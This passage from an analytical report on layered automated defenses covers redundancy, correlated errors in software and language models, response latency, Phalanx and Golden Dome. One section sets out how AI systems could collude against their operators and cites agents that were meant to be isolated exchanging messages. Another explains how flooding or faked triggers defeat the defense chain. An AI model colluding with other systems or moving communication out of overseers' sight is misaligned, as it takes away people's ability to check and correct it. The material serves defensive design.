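Iran's investigators and the Canadian team agree on much of this but disagree about the cause. The Iranian final report, of March 2021, attributes the launch to the misalignment, the lost message, the misidentification and the decision to fire without approval. Flight Safety Foundation's *Mistaken Identity* quotes the report's conclusion that the safeguards failed because of "an unanticipated error in threat identifications". Before the shootdown, Iran's military had rated the risk of misidentifying flights leaving the airport as "low", and its later review reached the same conclusion. Iran's investigators treated the military's conduct as outside their scope.

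The Canadian team also thought the launcher was probably misaligned, and it had no information contradicting the claim that the operator fired without approval. But it could not confirm that he ever tried to call, and it rejected his errors as the explanation for the disaster. Nine flights had left the airport before Flight 752, four of them after Iran says the unit moved and lost its alignment. Those four would probably also have appeared to come from the wrong direction. If the operator checked them with his commanders, as procedure required, the commanders had several chances to notice the error. Iran says the unit was on standby until five minutes before Flight 752 took off, which would explain why nobody noticed. The Canadian team thought it more likely that the unit had been operating since it moved.

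They also differ on the lost message. An Iranian general suggested that either jamming or a clogged network had blocked it. The Canadian team found no evidence of jamming and considered an overload plausible, but Iran had not explained whether the unit had a backup link. An overload is a worrying explanation for designers of safe defaults because a high alert creates the traffic that causes it, so the default is most likely to matter when the people relying on it are most afraid of an attack.

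Iran says its military, working through a center that shares civilian flight data with the armed forces, cleared the flight to start its engines at 5:55, about twenty minutes before the operator fired. The Canadian team could not establish whether that information, which could have saved the airliner, reached the operator's unit.

Canada lost 55 citizens, and its team had no access to the crash site, the witnesses or the operator. Some of its evidence is classified, so outsiders cannot check it. But its criticism of the open airspace does not rely on that evidence. If Iran had closed the airspace over Tehran, there would have been few or no airliners for the operator to mistake for a missile, and firing without an order would have been far less likely to kill anyone. With airliners overhead, holding fire was the only safe response when no reply came, but nothing in the launcher enforced it.

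## Whether separate systems fail separately

Four systems are safer than one only if they make different mistakes. In the 1980s, engineers measured how often separately written programs fail together, and researchers have recently made similar measurements with language models. Very capable AI systems might also cooperate with each other against the people who rely on them.

### What one shared cause does to the numbers

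In the hospital example, Detection raises about 10,000 false alarms a day. If the two systems' errors are independent, Assessment passes on 1% of these, or 100. But suppose a tenth of the false alarms come from an error that Assessment always makes too, such as relying on a misleading pattern that both models learned from the same training data. Assessment then passes on all 1,000 of those and 1% of the other 9,000, so about 1,090 false alarms a day reach Authorization.

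Let *d* be the share of harmless events that Detection flags, *s* the fraction of its false alarms that always fool Assessment too, and *a* the share of the other false alarms that Assessment passes on. The share of harmless events that gets past both systems is

*d* × [*s* + (1 − *s*) × *a*].

With *d* at 1%, *s* at 10% and *a* at 1%, this comes to 0.109% of the day's 999,990 harmless events. Other shared fractions give these results:

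| Shared fraction | False alarms passed on per day | Share of passed-on alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 8.6% |
| 1% | 199 | 4.5% |
| 5% | 595 | 1.6% |
| 10% | 1,090 | 0.9% |
| 50% | 5,050 | 0.2% |
| 100% | 10,000 | 0.1% |

A shared fraction of 1% doubles the false alarms, because Assessment's own error rate is also 1%. Above that, making Assessment more accurate hardly helps. At a shared fraction of 10%, halving its error rate lowers the daily total from 1,090 to 1,045, while halving the shared fraction lowers it to 595. A third check that passes 5% of false alarms would cut the 1,090 to about 55 if its errors were independent, but only to about 1,005 if the same cause made it fail too. With the hospital's usual losses, a shared fraction of 10% raises the expected loss after Assessment from about 106,000 units a day to about 1.1 million.

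The formula also covers misses when two systems back each other up. Suppose the hospital ran two detectors, each missing 1% of attacks, and either could raise the alert. Both would miss about one attack in 10,000 if their errors were independent, and about eleven in 10,000 if a tenth were shared. If they shared all their errors, the second detector would add nothing. Bybit's signers were close to this position because they all relied on one website.

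Testing each system alone will not reveal the problem. If engineers test Assessment on random harmless events, they will measure an error rate of about 1% and conclude that it works well. They have to test it on the false alarms that Detection raises. If it passes 10.9% of those on as threats, the shared fraction is (0.109 − 0.01) / (1 − 0.01), or 10%.

Even that number covers only accidental failures. An attacker who finds a disguise that gets past both systems can use it repeatedly, so the systems can share a far larger fraction of their failures under deliberate attack than in ordinary events.

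### Twenty-seven programs for one launch decision

N-version programming, the idea of getting reliability from several separately written programs, dates from 1978, according to *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). Several people each write a program from the same specification, and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. If two versions each fail in one case in a thousand and their failures are independent, both fail in one case in a million.

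In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether separately written versions of a small automated defense program fail independently. The program had to read simulated radar reflections, check them against a list of conditions, decide whether they came from a threat and, if so, signal the launch of an interceptor. Twenty-seven students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a version and were told not to discuss their work with one another. Each version had to pass 200 random tests, and each student got a different set because a common set might have removed the same faults from every program.

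Knight and Leveson ran the 27 programs on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a 28th program that had already been tested on several million. Six programs never failed, 17 failed on fewer than 0.1% of the cases, and the remaining four failed on fewer than 1%. Yet on some cases eight programs failed at once. If the programs had failed independently, even at the highest rates in those ranges, fewer than one in ten billion repetitions of the whole experiment would have produced such a case. Ganssle, editor of the engineering publication The Embedded Muse, quotes the conclusion that the model of independent errors "has to be rejected at the 99% confidence level".

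The students shared no code and could not copy each other's mistakes, but they were all solving the same problem, and some parts of it were harder than others. When asked in a questionnaire which parts they had found hardest, they gave surprisingly similar answers. This matters for a defense because the difficulty comes from the problem itself, so a different programmer would still face it.

The experiment covered a single problem, and most of the programmers had only a few months' work experience. Knight and Leveson also counted a failure whenever any of 241 outputs was wrong, although only one of them was the launch decision, so some joint failures would not have changed what the interceptor did. These limits don't make the coincidences less surprising. Knight and Leveson also cite supporting evidence from practice, a report by Taylor of common faults in about half of the redundant software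 systems in practical use in Europe.

Airbus used a pair of programs to control the slats and flaps of its A310 aircraft. If their outputs differed by too much, the system disconnected itself, and backup procedures let the crew land safely. In the Gothenburg area, Swedish State Railways' signals turned red when two programs disagreed. Both designs use disagreement as a warning, so neither gives a warning when both programs make the same mistake. The hospital could send every disagreement between Detection and Assessment to a person, but it should not treat agreement between them as proof that they are right.

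A second system is still worth having even if it shares some of its errors with the first. At a shared fraction of 10%, Assessment removes 89% of Detection's false alarms instead of 99%. Knight and Leveson warned against calculating a system's reliability as if the errors were independent and then relying on the result, for example by accepting less reliable components.

For a long time, people used N-version programming mostly in safety-critical systems, because five versions cost about five times as much as one. Language models have made extra versions cheap, and *Reliability via N-version programming* reports that people have started to experiment with them. But five versions written by one model may well share more faults than five written by five students. A designer would therefore want to use several models, though this helps only to the extent that the models differ.

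### Different models, the same wrong answers

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models, counting how often two models chose the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions they both got wrong. On a leaderboard with 71 models and 14,042 questions, the average pair did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed randomly among the wrong answers. On another, with 349 models and 12,032 questions that mostly had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no publicly stated link between the two.

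The 60% figure should not be used as the shared fraction in the hospital's formula. Kim and colleagues looked only at questions that both models got wrong, whereas the hospital needs to know how often Assessment errs when Detection does. Some wrong answers are also more plausible than others, so two models with nothing in common might still choose the same one.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) develops a score that is closer to what a defense needs. If two models each answer 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly and their errors are independent, they will be both right or both wrong on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%, of the questions. The score is the agreement above that level divided by the maximum possible agreement above it. If the models match on 91% of the questions, the score is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.5. When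 one model is wrong, the other is then wrong 55% of the time, compared with 10% if their errors were independent.

For two systems with equal error rates on a yes-or-no judgment, this score equals the shared fraction in the hospital's formula, since 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 is also 55%. The hospital could therefore calculate it from its own records, using harmless events for false alarms and attacks for misses. The full version of the score also accounts for how confident the models are and whether they choose different wrong answers.

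Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with models from other developers in the same group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Kim and colleagues found the same pattern with their own measure, even after accounting for developer, architecture and size.

Better models can still make a safer defense despite this trend. Suppose two older models each err on 10% of events with a shared fraction of 30%, and two newer ones each err on 2% with a shared fraction of 50%. The older models err together on 3.7% of events and the newer ones on about 1%, so the newer pair is safer. But the second older model catches 63% of the first one's errors, while the second newer model catches only 49%. As models improve, more of the safety comes from each model's own accuracy and less from the split.

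Both teams also asked models to grade other models' answers, a job that resembles Assessment. Kim and colleagues found that a judge marks a wrong answer correct when it would have given the same one, so it overrates models less accurate than itself. In the other study, the largest of three Qwen judges rated a small Qwen model 71% correct and a larger model from another family, Llama, 67% correct. On a multiple-choice version of the questions, which had known answers, the small model scored 41% and the larger one 51%. All nine judges tended to give higher ratings to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

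An assessor built on a model much like the detector's could approve the detector's mistaken alerts for the same reason. But neither team tested security alerts, and most of their models date from 2024 or earlier. Goel and colleagues also note that they have shown a correlation, and that proving causation would require a way to make a model less similar to others without making it worse.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) examined whether separate models make similar forecasting errors. It compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, which come from three competing developers, on 568 yes-or-no questions about events whose outcomes are now known. The errors of each pair of models had a correlation of 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. The paper suggests this is because the models were trained on much the same public internet, tuned in similar ways with human feedback, and built on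 similar architectures.

These correlations probably exaggerate the flaws the models share. If two sensible forecasters both give an event a 10% chance and it happens, they make the same large error without having any flaw in common. Some of the models may also have seen some answers in training. But shared errors weaken a defense whatever their cause, and two assessors reading the same misleading evidence will both be wrong even if each reasons well.

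### Which differences help

Buying Detection and Assessment from different companies is the easiest way to make them differ, but it seems to help only a little. In data from Kim and colleagues, two models from the same company chose the same wrong answer more often than two models from different companies, by 6.6 percentage points on one leaderboard and 2.2 on the other, after adjusting for accuracy and other recorded features. These differences are small beside the average rates of 42% and 60%.

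Using a different architecture may not be enough either. Sharing a base architecture added 7.6 points on the larger leaderboard, and Goel and colleagues found signs that even Mamba, an alternative to the transformer design most language models use, would not give enough diversity. Using different training data is more promising in principle, because overlap in the data is a leading explanation for the shared errors. A detector trained on the hospital's own network records should have less in common with a general language model than two general models have with each other, although neither team tested this by changing the data alone.

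Giving the systems different evidence helps with the difficulty Knight and Leveson's students had, where a problem is hard for everyone. No model, whoever trained it, can tell the equipment inventory from ransomware by the number of connections, but the IT department's calendar can show which it is. BioWatch's verification tests did not use different evidence.

A method without AI also breaks the link between the systems' errors, because a program that looks up a calendar entry wasn't trained on internet text and doesn't follow instructions in planted text. The program can still be wrong, for example when nobody entered an inventory in the calendar, but such errors have little to do with those of a language model. For the hospital, an AI detector and a few simple lookups in separate records would probably fail more independently than two excellent models reading the same log.

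A more independent system can still be the worse choice if it is too inaccurate. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which companies used language models to rank applicants. Companies that used each developer's latest model hired better people than companies that picked models at random, even though the latest models were more alike. In the hospital, replacing an assessor that has a 1% error rate and a 10% shared fraction with one that has 5% and 2% would lower the daily false alarms from 1,090 to 690. If the replacement's error rate were 10% instead, there would be 1,180 false alarms a day, more than with the original assessor. The hospital would also have to check how many real attacks each assessor dismisses.

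### Would the systems cooperate?

Separate systems can make the same errors without intending to, whereas collusion means that they work together toward an outcome their operators do not want, for instance by approving each other's harmful proposals. Drexler argues in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* that designers can make collusion a losing strategy even for self-interested systems far more capable than people.

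Drexler's argument draws on elementary game theory. Collusion is easy among a few similar systems that communicate freely, repeatedly face the same kind of decision, can see what the others do, and all know that these conditions hold. It becomes fragile when many systems have different histories and opposed objectives, information flows only through narrow channels, each decision is a one-off, and a single defector can spoil it. He adds that good engineering favors the conditions that make collusion fragile. Developers who want reliable answers will use several competing systems to make proposals and several critics to look for faults, and any one critic might expose the rest.

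The hospital's defense meets only some of these conditions. A wrongful isolation requires both a false assessment and an approval, so one honest system can prevent it. But Detection or Assessment can ignore a real attack alone, without colluding. Collusion is also easier because there are only four systems and they interact repeatedly, handling thousands of alerts a day. Drexler would run a fixed model on each alert with no memory of the others, but an authorizer has to keep track of its earlier approvals. A simple counter outside the model could do that without giving the model a history.

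The evidence on correlated errors makes it harder to assume that the systems are diverse. Models that make the same mistakes don't necessarily have the same aims, but they come from similar data and training, and Drexler lists that kind of shared history as a help to collusion. A designer also can't assume that the systems will communicate only through the narrow channels provided. In August 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported that about 1,200 OpenAI agents that should have been working in isolation had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Whoever runs a split defense therefore has to check continuously that the systems are still separate.

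Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of advanced AI, rejected Drexler's argument in an online discussion. He argued that if twenty systems much smarter than people would all do better by cooperating than by exposing one another, it is hubris to think that people can prevent them from cooperating. Their goals don't have to be alike, because some bargain leaves any two systems better off unless they want almost exactly opposite things. Yudkowsky also thinks that such systems could predict each other's choices well enough to rely on them, while people could not predict the systems. If he is right, restricting communication would not be enough, because the systems could cooperate by predicting each other.

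Drexler replied that ruling out a promising approach requires something like a theorem, and that talk of generic "smart entities" does not provide one. Yudkowsky didn't expect anyone to produce a formal proof. He also accepted that weaker AI systems might well fail to cooperate, but asked what they could do to protect the world from stronger ones a few months later. Drexler answered that systems with focused abilities could excel at engineering design, planning and simulated attacks, and so help people build strong defenses first.

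Yudkowsky's argument has little force for a hospital today, because it applies only to systems that care about outcomes beyond their task and know enough about each other to count on cooperation. A detector that scores one group of records and keeps nothing has little to bargain with, and Yudkowsky himself concedes the point for systems of modest ability. Shared errors are the more pressing problem there. For systems far beyond human ability, neither side has experimental evidence. Drexler's demand for a theorem is reasonable for deciding whether the idea deserves research, but it is the wrong standard for someone about to depend on the safeguard, who needs positive reasons to think it works.

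The researcher David Dalrymple, writing as davidad, takes a position between the two in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*. He finds Drexler convincing that designers can make collusion very unlikely, but thinks it takes careful design and large ensembles. Four systems are uncomfortably few by that standard. In an unconstrained game between two systems, such as a debate in which each argues against the other, he agrees with Yudkowsky and expects the probability of collusion to approach 1 as the systems become superintelligent.

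His own design separates learning a model of the world, planning with that model, and acting. Many components estimate the current state of the world, so that it would take many of them to falsify the estimate. He also uses clever AI where it can affect how fast a computation runs but not whether the result is correct. For example, an AI could suggest where to search for a proof, and a simple, trusted program would check the proof.

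The hospital can use this approach for some of its work. Several AI planners could look for the least disruptive set of ports to close, while an ordinary program verifies that the plan cuts off every infected machine on the list and leaves the intensive care monitors connected. Colluding planners could waste time, but the program would reject any plan that broke either rule. No such program can verify that the list is right, because whether an event is an attack is a judgment about the world. The hospital still needs independent evidence for that judgment. Dalrymple's larger plan also depends on hypotheses, including that people could fully understand a model of the world accurate enough for the task. In 2024 he marked the draft as largely superseded by his later work.

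### One component with all the dangerous ability

Another objection doesn't depend on collusion. In *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022), Nate Soares presents it in an imaginary conversation with Drexler, warning that he may be misrepresenting the real Drexler. Soares argues that if developers split AI into services, either no service captures the heart of intelligence and the services are too weak to matter, or one has so much general ability that the whole problem of controlling a dangerous AI reappears inside it.

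A commenter on Dalrymple's post points out that this confuses two of Drexler's ideas: that developers can do useful work with narrow services, and that even superintelligent systems can keep each other honest. The second idea assumes no limit on a component's intelligence. Dalrymple accepts that the planner in his design would have most of the system's ability, and he relies on formal checks of its plans to contain it.

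Soares was writing about using AI to protect the whole world from more dangerous AI, and the first half of his dilemma is much weaker for a smaller task. A service that only recognizes ransomware is far from general intelligence but still useful to a hospital. The second half applies to any defense that uses a powerful general model in one of the four positions. That position is most likely to be assessment, since investigating an unfamiliar alert takes broad knowledge and the ability to plan. Giving the model a narrow role doesn't remove its other abilities, and a sufficiently capable one might find a way to reach the hospital's machines without going through authorization.

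The hospital can reduce that risk by giving Assessment the least capable model that does the job well and putting the strictest limits on whichever component has the most general model. But if attackers use very capable AI, a less capable model may miss their attacks, and the hospital will be under pressure to install a stronger one.

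## What the separation costs in time

Each system in the chain takes time, and each handoff adds more. The total has to fit within the decision window, the time between the first sign of a threat and the last moment when a response still helps.

### A budget of sixty seconds

Suppose the ransomware on the radiology workstation needs 60 seconds after its first suspicious connections to infect a second machine. That is the hospital's decision window. If no alert has to wait in a queue, the chain takes 17.5 seconds.

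| Step | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Detection | 2 |
| Assessment | 8 |
| Authorization | 5 |
| Actuation | 1 |
| Three handoffs | 1.5 |
| Total | 17.5 |

The separation itself adds only the 1.5 seconds of handoffs, because a single program doing the same work would still need the other 16 seconds. The budget also assumes that Detection updates its count of recent connections as each record arrives. If Detection instead waited for a five-minute batch of records to close, the wait could last five times as long as the whole window. An analyst's five-minute review of the alert would also take five times as long as the window.

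Waiting is the larger problem. If the authorizer needs 5 seconds for an average request, its service rate is 0.2 requests a second. Assume that requests arrive at random, that some take longer than others, also at random, and that the authorizer handles them one at a time. The mean time a request spends there, including its own processing, is then

1 / (service rate − arrival rate).

When requests arrive at half the rate the authorizer can handle, each spends an average of 1 / (0.2 − 0.1), or 10 seconds, at the authorizer, and the whole chain takes an average of 22.5 seconds. At 90% of capacity, that time rises to 1 / (0.2 − 0.18), or 50 seconds, and the chain takes an average of 62.5 seconds, which is longer than the window.

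The average understates the damage because individual requests can take much longer. In this kind of queue, the share of requests that spend more than *t* seconds at the authorizer is e^(−*t*/*m*), where *m* is the mean time there. The other steps take 12.5 seconds, so a response is late if its request spends more than 47.5 seconds at the authorizer.

| Load on the authorizer | Mean time there | Mean total | Responses that come too late |
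|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 s | 22.5 s | 0.9% |
| 75% | 20 s | 32.5 s | 9% |
| 90% | 50 s | 62.5 s | 39% |
| 95% | 100 s | 112.5 s | 62% |

At 75% load, the mean total time is about half the window, yet one response in eleven comes too late. To keep late responses below 1%, the hospital has to leave the authorizer idle about half the time.

### Flooding the chain

An attacker can therefore defeat the split by sending it more work than it can finish, without fooling every system. On an ordinary day, about 109 alerts get past Assessment and keep the authorizer busy 0.6% of the time. Reaching 90% load would take nearly eleven requests a minute, more than 140 times the ordinary rate. A short burst needs fewer requests. If each request takes 5 seconds, nine false ones that arrive just before the real one delay it by 45 seconds, long enough for the workstation to infect its neighbor before Actuation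 closes the port.

Assessment is easier to flood because it receives every alert. A single assessor that spends 8 seconds on each alert could handle 10,800 a day. Detection raises about 10,010 a day, so the assessor would be busy 93% of the time and an average alert would spend about 109 seconds at this stage, even without an attacker. The hospital therefore has to run several copies in parallel, perhaps ten. Copies of the same model don't improve accuracy, but they clear the queue as well as different models would.

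The authorizer is harder to copy because it has to track its earlier approvals, and several copies would need to share one count. The hospital could instead have it handle the most serious requests first, but attackers would then forge alerts about intensive care. Separate quotas for each ward are harder to abuse, because a flood from one ward delays only that ward's requests. The authorizer could also treat forty requests with the same apparent cause as one. If a request still comes too late, the defense uses the safe default that staff chose for that machine.

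### How much time real attacks leave

The best-known figures for how fast intruders spread come from security companies, which count incidents among their own customers and sell products advertised as quick to respond. One of them, CrowdStrike, publishes a "breakout time", the time an intruder takes to get from the first machine to another. For criminal groups, it reported an average of 48 minutes in 2024, with a fastest case of 51 seconds, and an average of 29 minutes in 2025, with a fastest case of 27 seconds.

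A person could review every serious alert before the hospital acted if the window were 29 minutes. If it were 27 seconds, the machine-only chain would finish in time when the authorizer was idle, but at half load nearly one response in four would come too late. The real window is shorter than either figure because CrowdStrike measures from the moment the intruder gets in, and Detection may not see the first sign until later.

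The average time from the disclosure of a software flaw to its first known use in an attack fell below a month in 2025 and below a day in 2026, according to the Zero Day Clock, an industry tracker cited in a 2026 opinion piece in The Cipher Brief. People sometimes use this figure to argue for automatic defense. It is a good reason for the hospital to install patches faster, but it doesn't measure how quickly an intruder moves from one workstation to the next.

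An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States, which was enough time for the warning conferences of 1979 and 1980. A defense designed to hit the missile during its boost phase, while the engines are still burning, has only three to five minutes, and detection and the interceptor's flight take up much of that. Suppose the missile burns for 180 seconds, the sensors need 45 to detect it and work out its course, and the nearest interceptor needs 110 to reach it. That leaves 25 seconds for assessing the threat and authorizing the shot. A chain as quick as the hospital's would fit, but the five-minute conference of March 1980 would have ended after the engines had shut off.

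### Phalanx, a gun that does all four jobs

A subsonic missile skimming the sea at 300 meters a second covers the last five kilometers to a ship in under 17 seconds. The hospital's chain would finish just after the missile hit. Since 1980 the US Navy has fitted its ships with Phalanx, a last defense against such missiles that combines a search radar, a tracking radar, a computer and a 20-millimeter gun on one mounting. In automatic mode, Phalanx finds an incoming object, decides whether to treat it as a threat, fires, and checks whether it hit the object, without sending any messages outside the mounting.

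This design has advantages besides speed. An enemy cannot cut the link between Phalanx's radar and its gun by jamming the ship's communications, and the gun keeps working if the rest of the ship's combat system fails. In January 2024, CNN reported, the destroyer Gravely used Phalanx to shoot down a Houthi cruise missile that had come within about a mile. At 300 meters a second, a missile covers that distance in a little over five seconds.

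Combining these steps in one system leaves Phalanx without a second check on its targets. Its computer tests whether an object is heading for the ship and moving at a speed within set limits, but it cannot tell friend from foe. During the 1991 Gulf War, the frigate Jarrett's Phalanx was in automatic mode when the battleship Missouri released chaff, strips of material that confuse radar. The gun fired at the chaff and four rounds hit the Missouri, though nobody was hurt. In a 1996 exercise, a Phalanx on a Japanese destroyer shot down an American plane that was towing its practice target. Both crew members ejected and survived.

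A person still authorizes Phalanx to fire, but in advance, by choosing its mode. Crews can also err by choosing a mode that is too restrictive. When an Iraqi jet fired two missiles at the frigate Stark in 1987, the ship's Phalanx was on standby. Both missiles hit, and 37 sailors died.

Phalanx is fast mostly because its targets are easy to recognize. An object that flies straight at a warship at hundreds of meters a second is probably a missile, so a simple test is usually enough. Such a test would be much harder to write for the hospital, where ransomware and the equipment inventory open the same connections. Combining the four functions there would save only the 1.5 seconds of handoffs, unless the designers also gave up the search for better evidence. That search takes most of the 8 seconds and removes 99% of the false alarms.

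### Pre-authorization

If the hospital's staff have already permitted a response, the chain can skip the authorizer. A rule might let Actuation isolate any office computer that Assessment labels as infected, but only at night and no more than five in ten minutes. Software can check those conditions almost instantly, so the total falls from 17.5 seconds to 12, and a queue at the authorizer no longer delays the response.

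In exchange, the hospital gives up its last chance to consider anything its staff did not foresee. The rule also makes Assessment a better target, since an attacker who controls its labels can isolate office computers up to the limit. Under a similar rule, the Patriot batteries of 2003 treated the machine's label as permission to fire.

In 1957 President Eisenhower secretly issued the best-known pre-authorization, which let some commanders use nuclear weapons in specific circumstances if they could not reach him. Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear war planner, thought the most legitimate purpose of such an arrangement was to show the Soviet Union that it could not paralyze US forces by destroying Washington. The political scientist Peter Feaver told the Senate in 2017 that delegation may upset an enemy's plans for a first strike but raises the risk of unauthorized or confused use.

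The condition was much less exceptional than it sounds. By Ellsberg's account, the link between Washington and the Pacific command in Hawaii failed for part of every day, so Admiral Harry Felt, who led that command, held the authority daily. He also passed it down, on similar terms, to commanders whose ships and bases regularly lost contact with Hawaii. A hospital that pre-authorizes isolation "when the authorizer does not answer" should first check how often that happened last year.

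Presidents Kennedy and Johnson kept Eisenhower's arrangement essentially unchanged, and the government did not publicly confirm it until 1998. Ellsberg found the secrecy paradoxical, because delegation can deter a surprise attack only if the enemy knows about it.

Public warnings suit pre-authorization better than interceptor launches do. Gopalaswamy and Dant (2026), in *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire*, describe how Israel's Home Front Command, the military's civil defense branch, can warn the public within seconds of a radar detection. Nobody has to approve the warning, because the command wrote the rules beforehand and has rehearsed them against thousands of real launches. A false warning sends people to shelters for a while, though after many false warnings people could learn to ignore the next one. An interceptor launched by mistake does more harm, and few militaries have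 thousands of real launches to learn from.

### Holding actions and parallel stages

Besides covering for a broken link, a holding action, such as the ten-minute block on the workstation's file-sharing connections, can be imposed while the defense is still assessing the threat or seeking permission.

The value of a hold depends heavily on where in the chain it begins. Suppose approval would come too late for one real attack in ten, and a hold would save the full 10,000 units in those cases. Right after Detection, when one alert in a thousand is real, a hold saves 10,000 × 0.1 × 0.001, or 1 unit on average. After Assessment, when 8.6% are real, it saves about 86. If a ten-minute block causes staff 20 units of trouble, it is worth imposing after Assessment but not right after Detection. Holding every machine that Detection flags would also keep about 70 machines blocked at any moment, compared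 with fewer than one if the hold waits for Assessment.

The hospital gives up some control in return, because a hold is a small action that nobody approved. If the defense can renew the hold without limit, it amounts to isolation without permission, so the staff should allow one renewal at most. In military defense, the other side may see the step. When US bomber crews started their engines on a false alarm in June 1980, they could shut them down again, but a rival watching them could have taken it for the start of an attack.

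Stages could also run in parallel to save time, with the authorizer starting work as soon as Detection raises an alert and issuing a conditional approval, valid only if Assessment confirms the threat. If the authorizer were idle, this would cut the average total from 17.5 seconds to about 13.5. In the hospital, however, the authorizer would have to rule on all 10,010 alerts a day instead of 109, which would keep it busy 58% of the time and raise the average total to about 18.6 seconds. Running the stages in parallel would save time there only if the hospital limited it to a few alerts, such as those with the highest scores, or gave the authorizer more capacity.

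Parallel work also weakens authorization. An authorizer that starts before Assessment has found the cause and severity cannot consider them, so its approvals have to be more general. Actuation would hold many conditional approvals that need only one more message to take effect, and an attacker who could forge that message could choose from thousands of actions.

### Authority that grows with the threat

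A defense can require approval for everything on a quiet day and let machines do more on their own as an attack grows. Once Assessment has confirmed ten infections in ten minutes, for example, the hospital might let Actuation isolate office computers without approval. This saves time when the queue is longest and each second of delay does the most harm.

The trigger is the weak point because an attacker who can fake ten infections can make the defense act without authorization and use it to cut off healthy machines. Once the trigger fires, the people and systems that could notice the deception no longer have a say in the decision.

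White (2026), in *Untying the OODA Loop* (US Army War College War Room), describes the same danger in military systems. The OODA loop is the strategist John Boyd's model of combat, in which a fighter observes, orients, decides and acts. White warns that AI is shortening this to predicting and acting, as algorithms trigger a response once their confidence reaches a threshold. An enemy can deceive such algorithms, rare events can make them fail, and two opposing ones can drive each other into a crisis. White wants commanders to set the thresholds, stress-test the algorithms and install circuit breakers that stop them automatically, all before the fight. A circuit breaker would have to monitor something other than the algorithm's confidence, which can be very high even when the algorithm has been deceived.

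### Golden Dome

Golden Dome, the planned missile shield for the United States, has turned these choices into a public dispute. President Trump ordered it in January 2025. Guetlein (2026) told the Senate in *Statement by General Michael A. Guetlein, Director of Golden Dome for America* that the country's existing defense was built for limited threats from states like North Korea and Iran. The new one is meant to link sensors and interceptors on land, at sea, in the air and in space against large attacks by Russia or China. He put the cost at about $185 billion through 2035. The first stage is narrower, and Guetlein said that by 2028 it would protect against an attack by a rogue state or one meant to destroy the national leadership, according to Defense Daily's *NORTHCOM’s JTF-Gold Helping Set Up Defensive Cyber for Golden Dome*.

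Lisa Porter, a former deputy under secretary of defense for research and engineering, argued at a Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance event that the timelines rule out any human role during an attack (*Virtual CRT Space Based Interceptors*, transcript, 2025). She said many sensors in different places would have to guide many interceptors against many missiles and decoys. The enemy would jam communications and feed the sensors false data, so no command center could count on seeing the whole fight. She concluded that the system has to be decentralized and that machines have to make the decisions.

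Her most striking figure concerns hypersonic missiles, which fly very fast and can maneuver. An interceptor chasing one has less than about seven seconds between its last outside update and the moment it has to find the target itself. But someone or something has already authorized the launch by then, and nobody proposes that a person steer an interceptor through its final seconds. The number of missiles is a stronger argument, because if 200 arrive over ten minutes, a crew that approves each shot has three seconds for each, too little to check anything.

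Even if Porter is right about people, her argument does not require a single machine to do everything. Tests of *Faramesh* and of Tallam's program showed that ordinary software applying written rules can decide in a few thousandths of a second or less, so a separate authorizer beside each launcher would use very little of a seven-second limit. Losing the overview is the harder problem, because an authorizer cut off from the others cannot count what they have approved, and two launchers might both use their interceptors on the same decoy.

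Guetlein, who runs the program, said in August 2026 that operators should be able to choose the degree of automation, "from none to fully automated" (Defense Daily, *Golden Dome's Space-Based Interceptor Competition Passes First Test; Homeland System Needs AI*, 2026). Gopalaswamy and Dant quote his September 14 remarks that people could approve everything in peacetime and that automation would increase as the threat accelerated.

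They replied in October 2026 that this describes a slider but leaves open who moves it. They ask who judges that the threat has accelerated, which shots the system then takes by itself and which it refuses, and what happens once an enemy learns what moves the slider. They want the government to write these rules and rehearse them long before anyone needs them, as Israel did for its warnings. They see these as largely questions of authority, which nuclear command settled through doctrine and law.

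The false alarm of November 1979 shows why a threat should be confirmed before automation is increased. Simulated data in NORAD's computers looked like a large Soviet attack, which is when an operator would turn automation up. Doing so would have removed the people who found the mistake from the process. A written rule could require two kinds of sensor to agree before the setting rises, give the decision to someone other than the overloaded crew, and return the setting to its old level after a few minutes unless that person renews it. The rule could also forbid some shots at every setting, such as one at a rocket whose launch another country has announced.

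Gopalaswamy and Dant support Golden Dome and work in the industry that hopes to build it, so their call for a new government requirement is partly a call for more contracts. They say the awards so far have bought interceptors, spacecraft and launches but no rule that connects a sensor to a weapon. That is probably too strong if it means nobody is building the decision system. MeriTalk's *First Golden Dome Site Is Operational* reports that the program has command and control under contract and, by Guetlein's account, tested it successfully in December 2025 and again in summer 2026. DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026) quotes his deputy saying the first large tests examined software and the links between sensors and weapons. Neither outlet reports a test of rules for raising automation, though the program keeps much of its design secret and may have such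 rules.

Some contractors propose a middle position. In Defense One's *New Golden Dome details emerge from industry day* (2025), Dan Wald of the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton describes machines that recommend shots while people supervise, which could reduce a crew from a dozen to two. The Cipher Brief argues that in arrangements like this, human reviewers lose the time the machine saved if they redo its work and add little if they don't. Two people watching hundreds of engagements could not check each one, but they could notice that the system was firing at nothing and stop it. They would need their own view of the sensor data and a stop command that reaches every launcher, and the jamming Porter expects could block both.

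Clear authority also helps when there is plenty of time. Gopalaswamy and Dant write that in December 2023, drones flew over Joint Base Langley-Eustis in Virginia on 17 nights in a row. The base detected them but could not establish their purpose, and nobody had the authority to act.

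## Failures at the handoffs between systems

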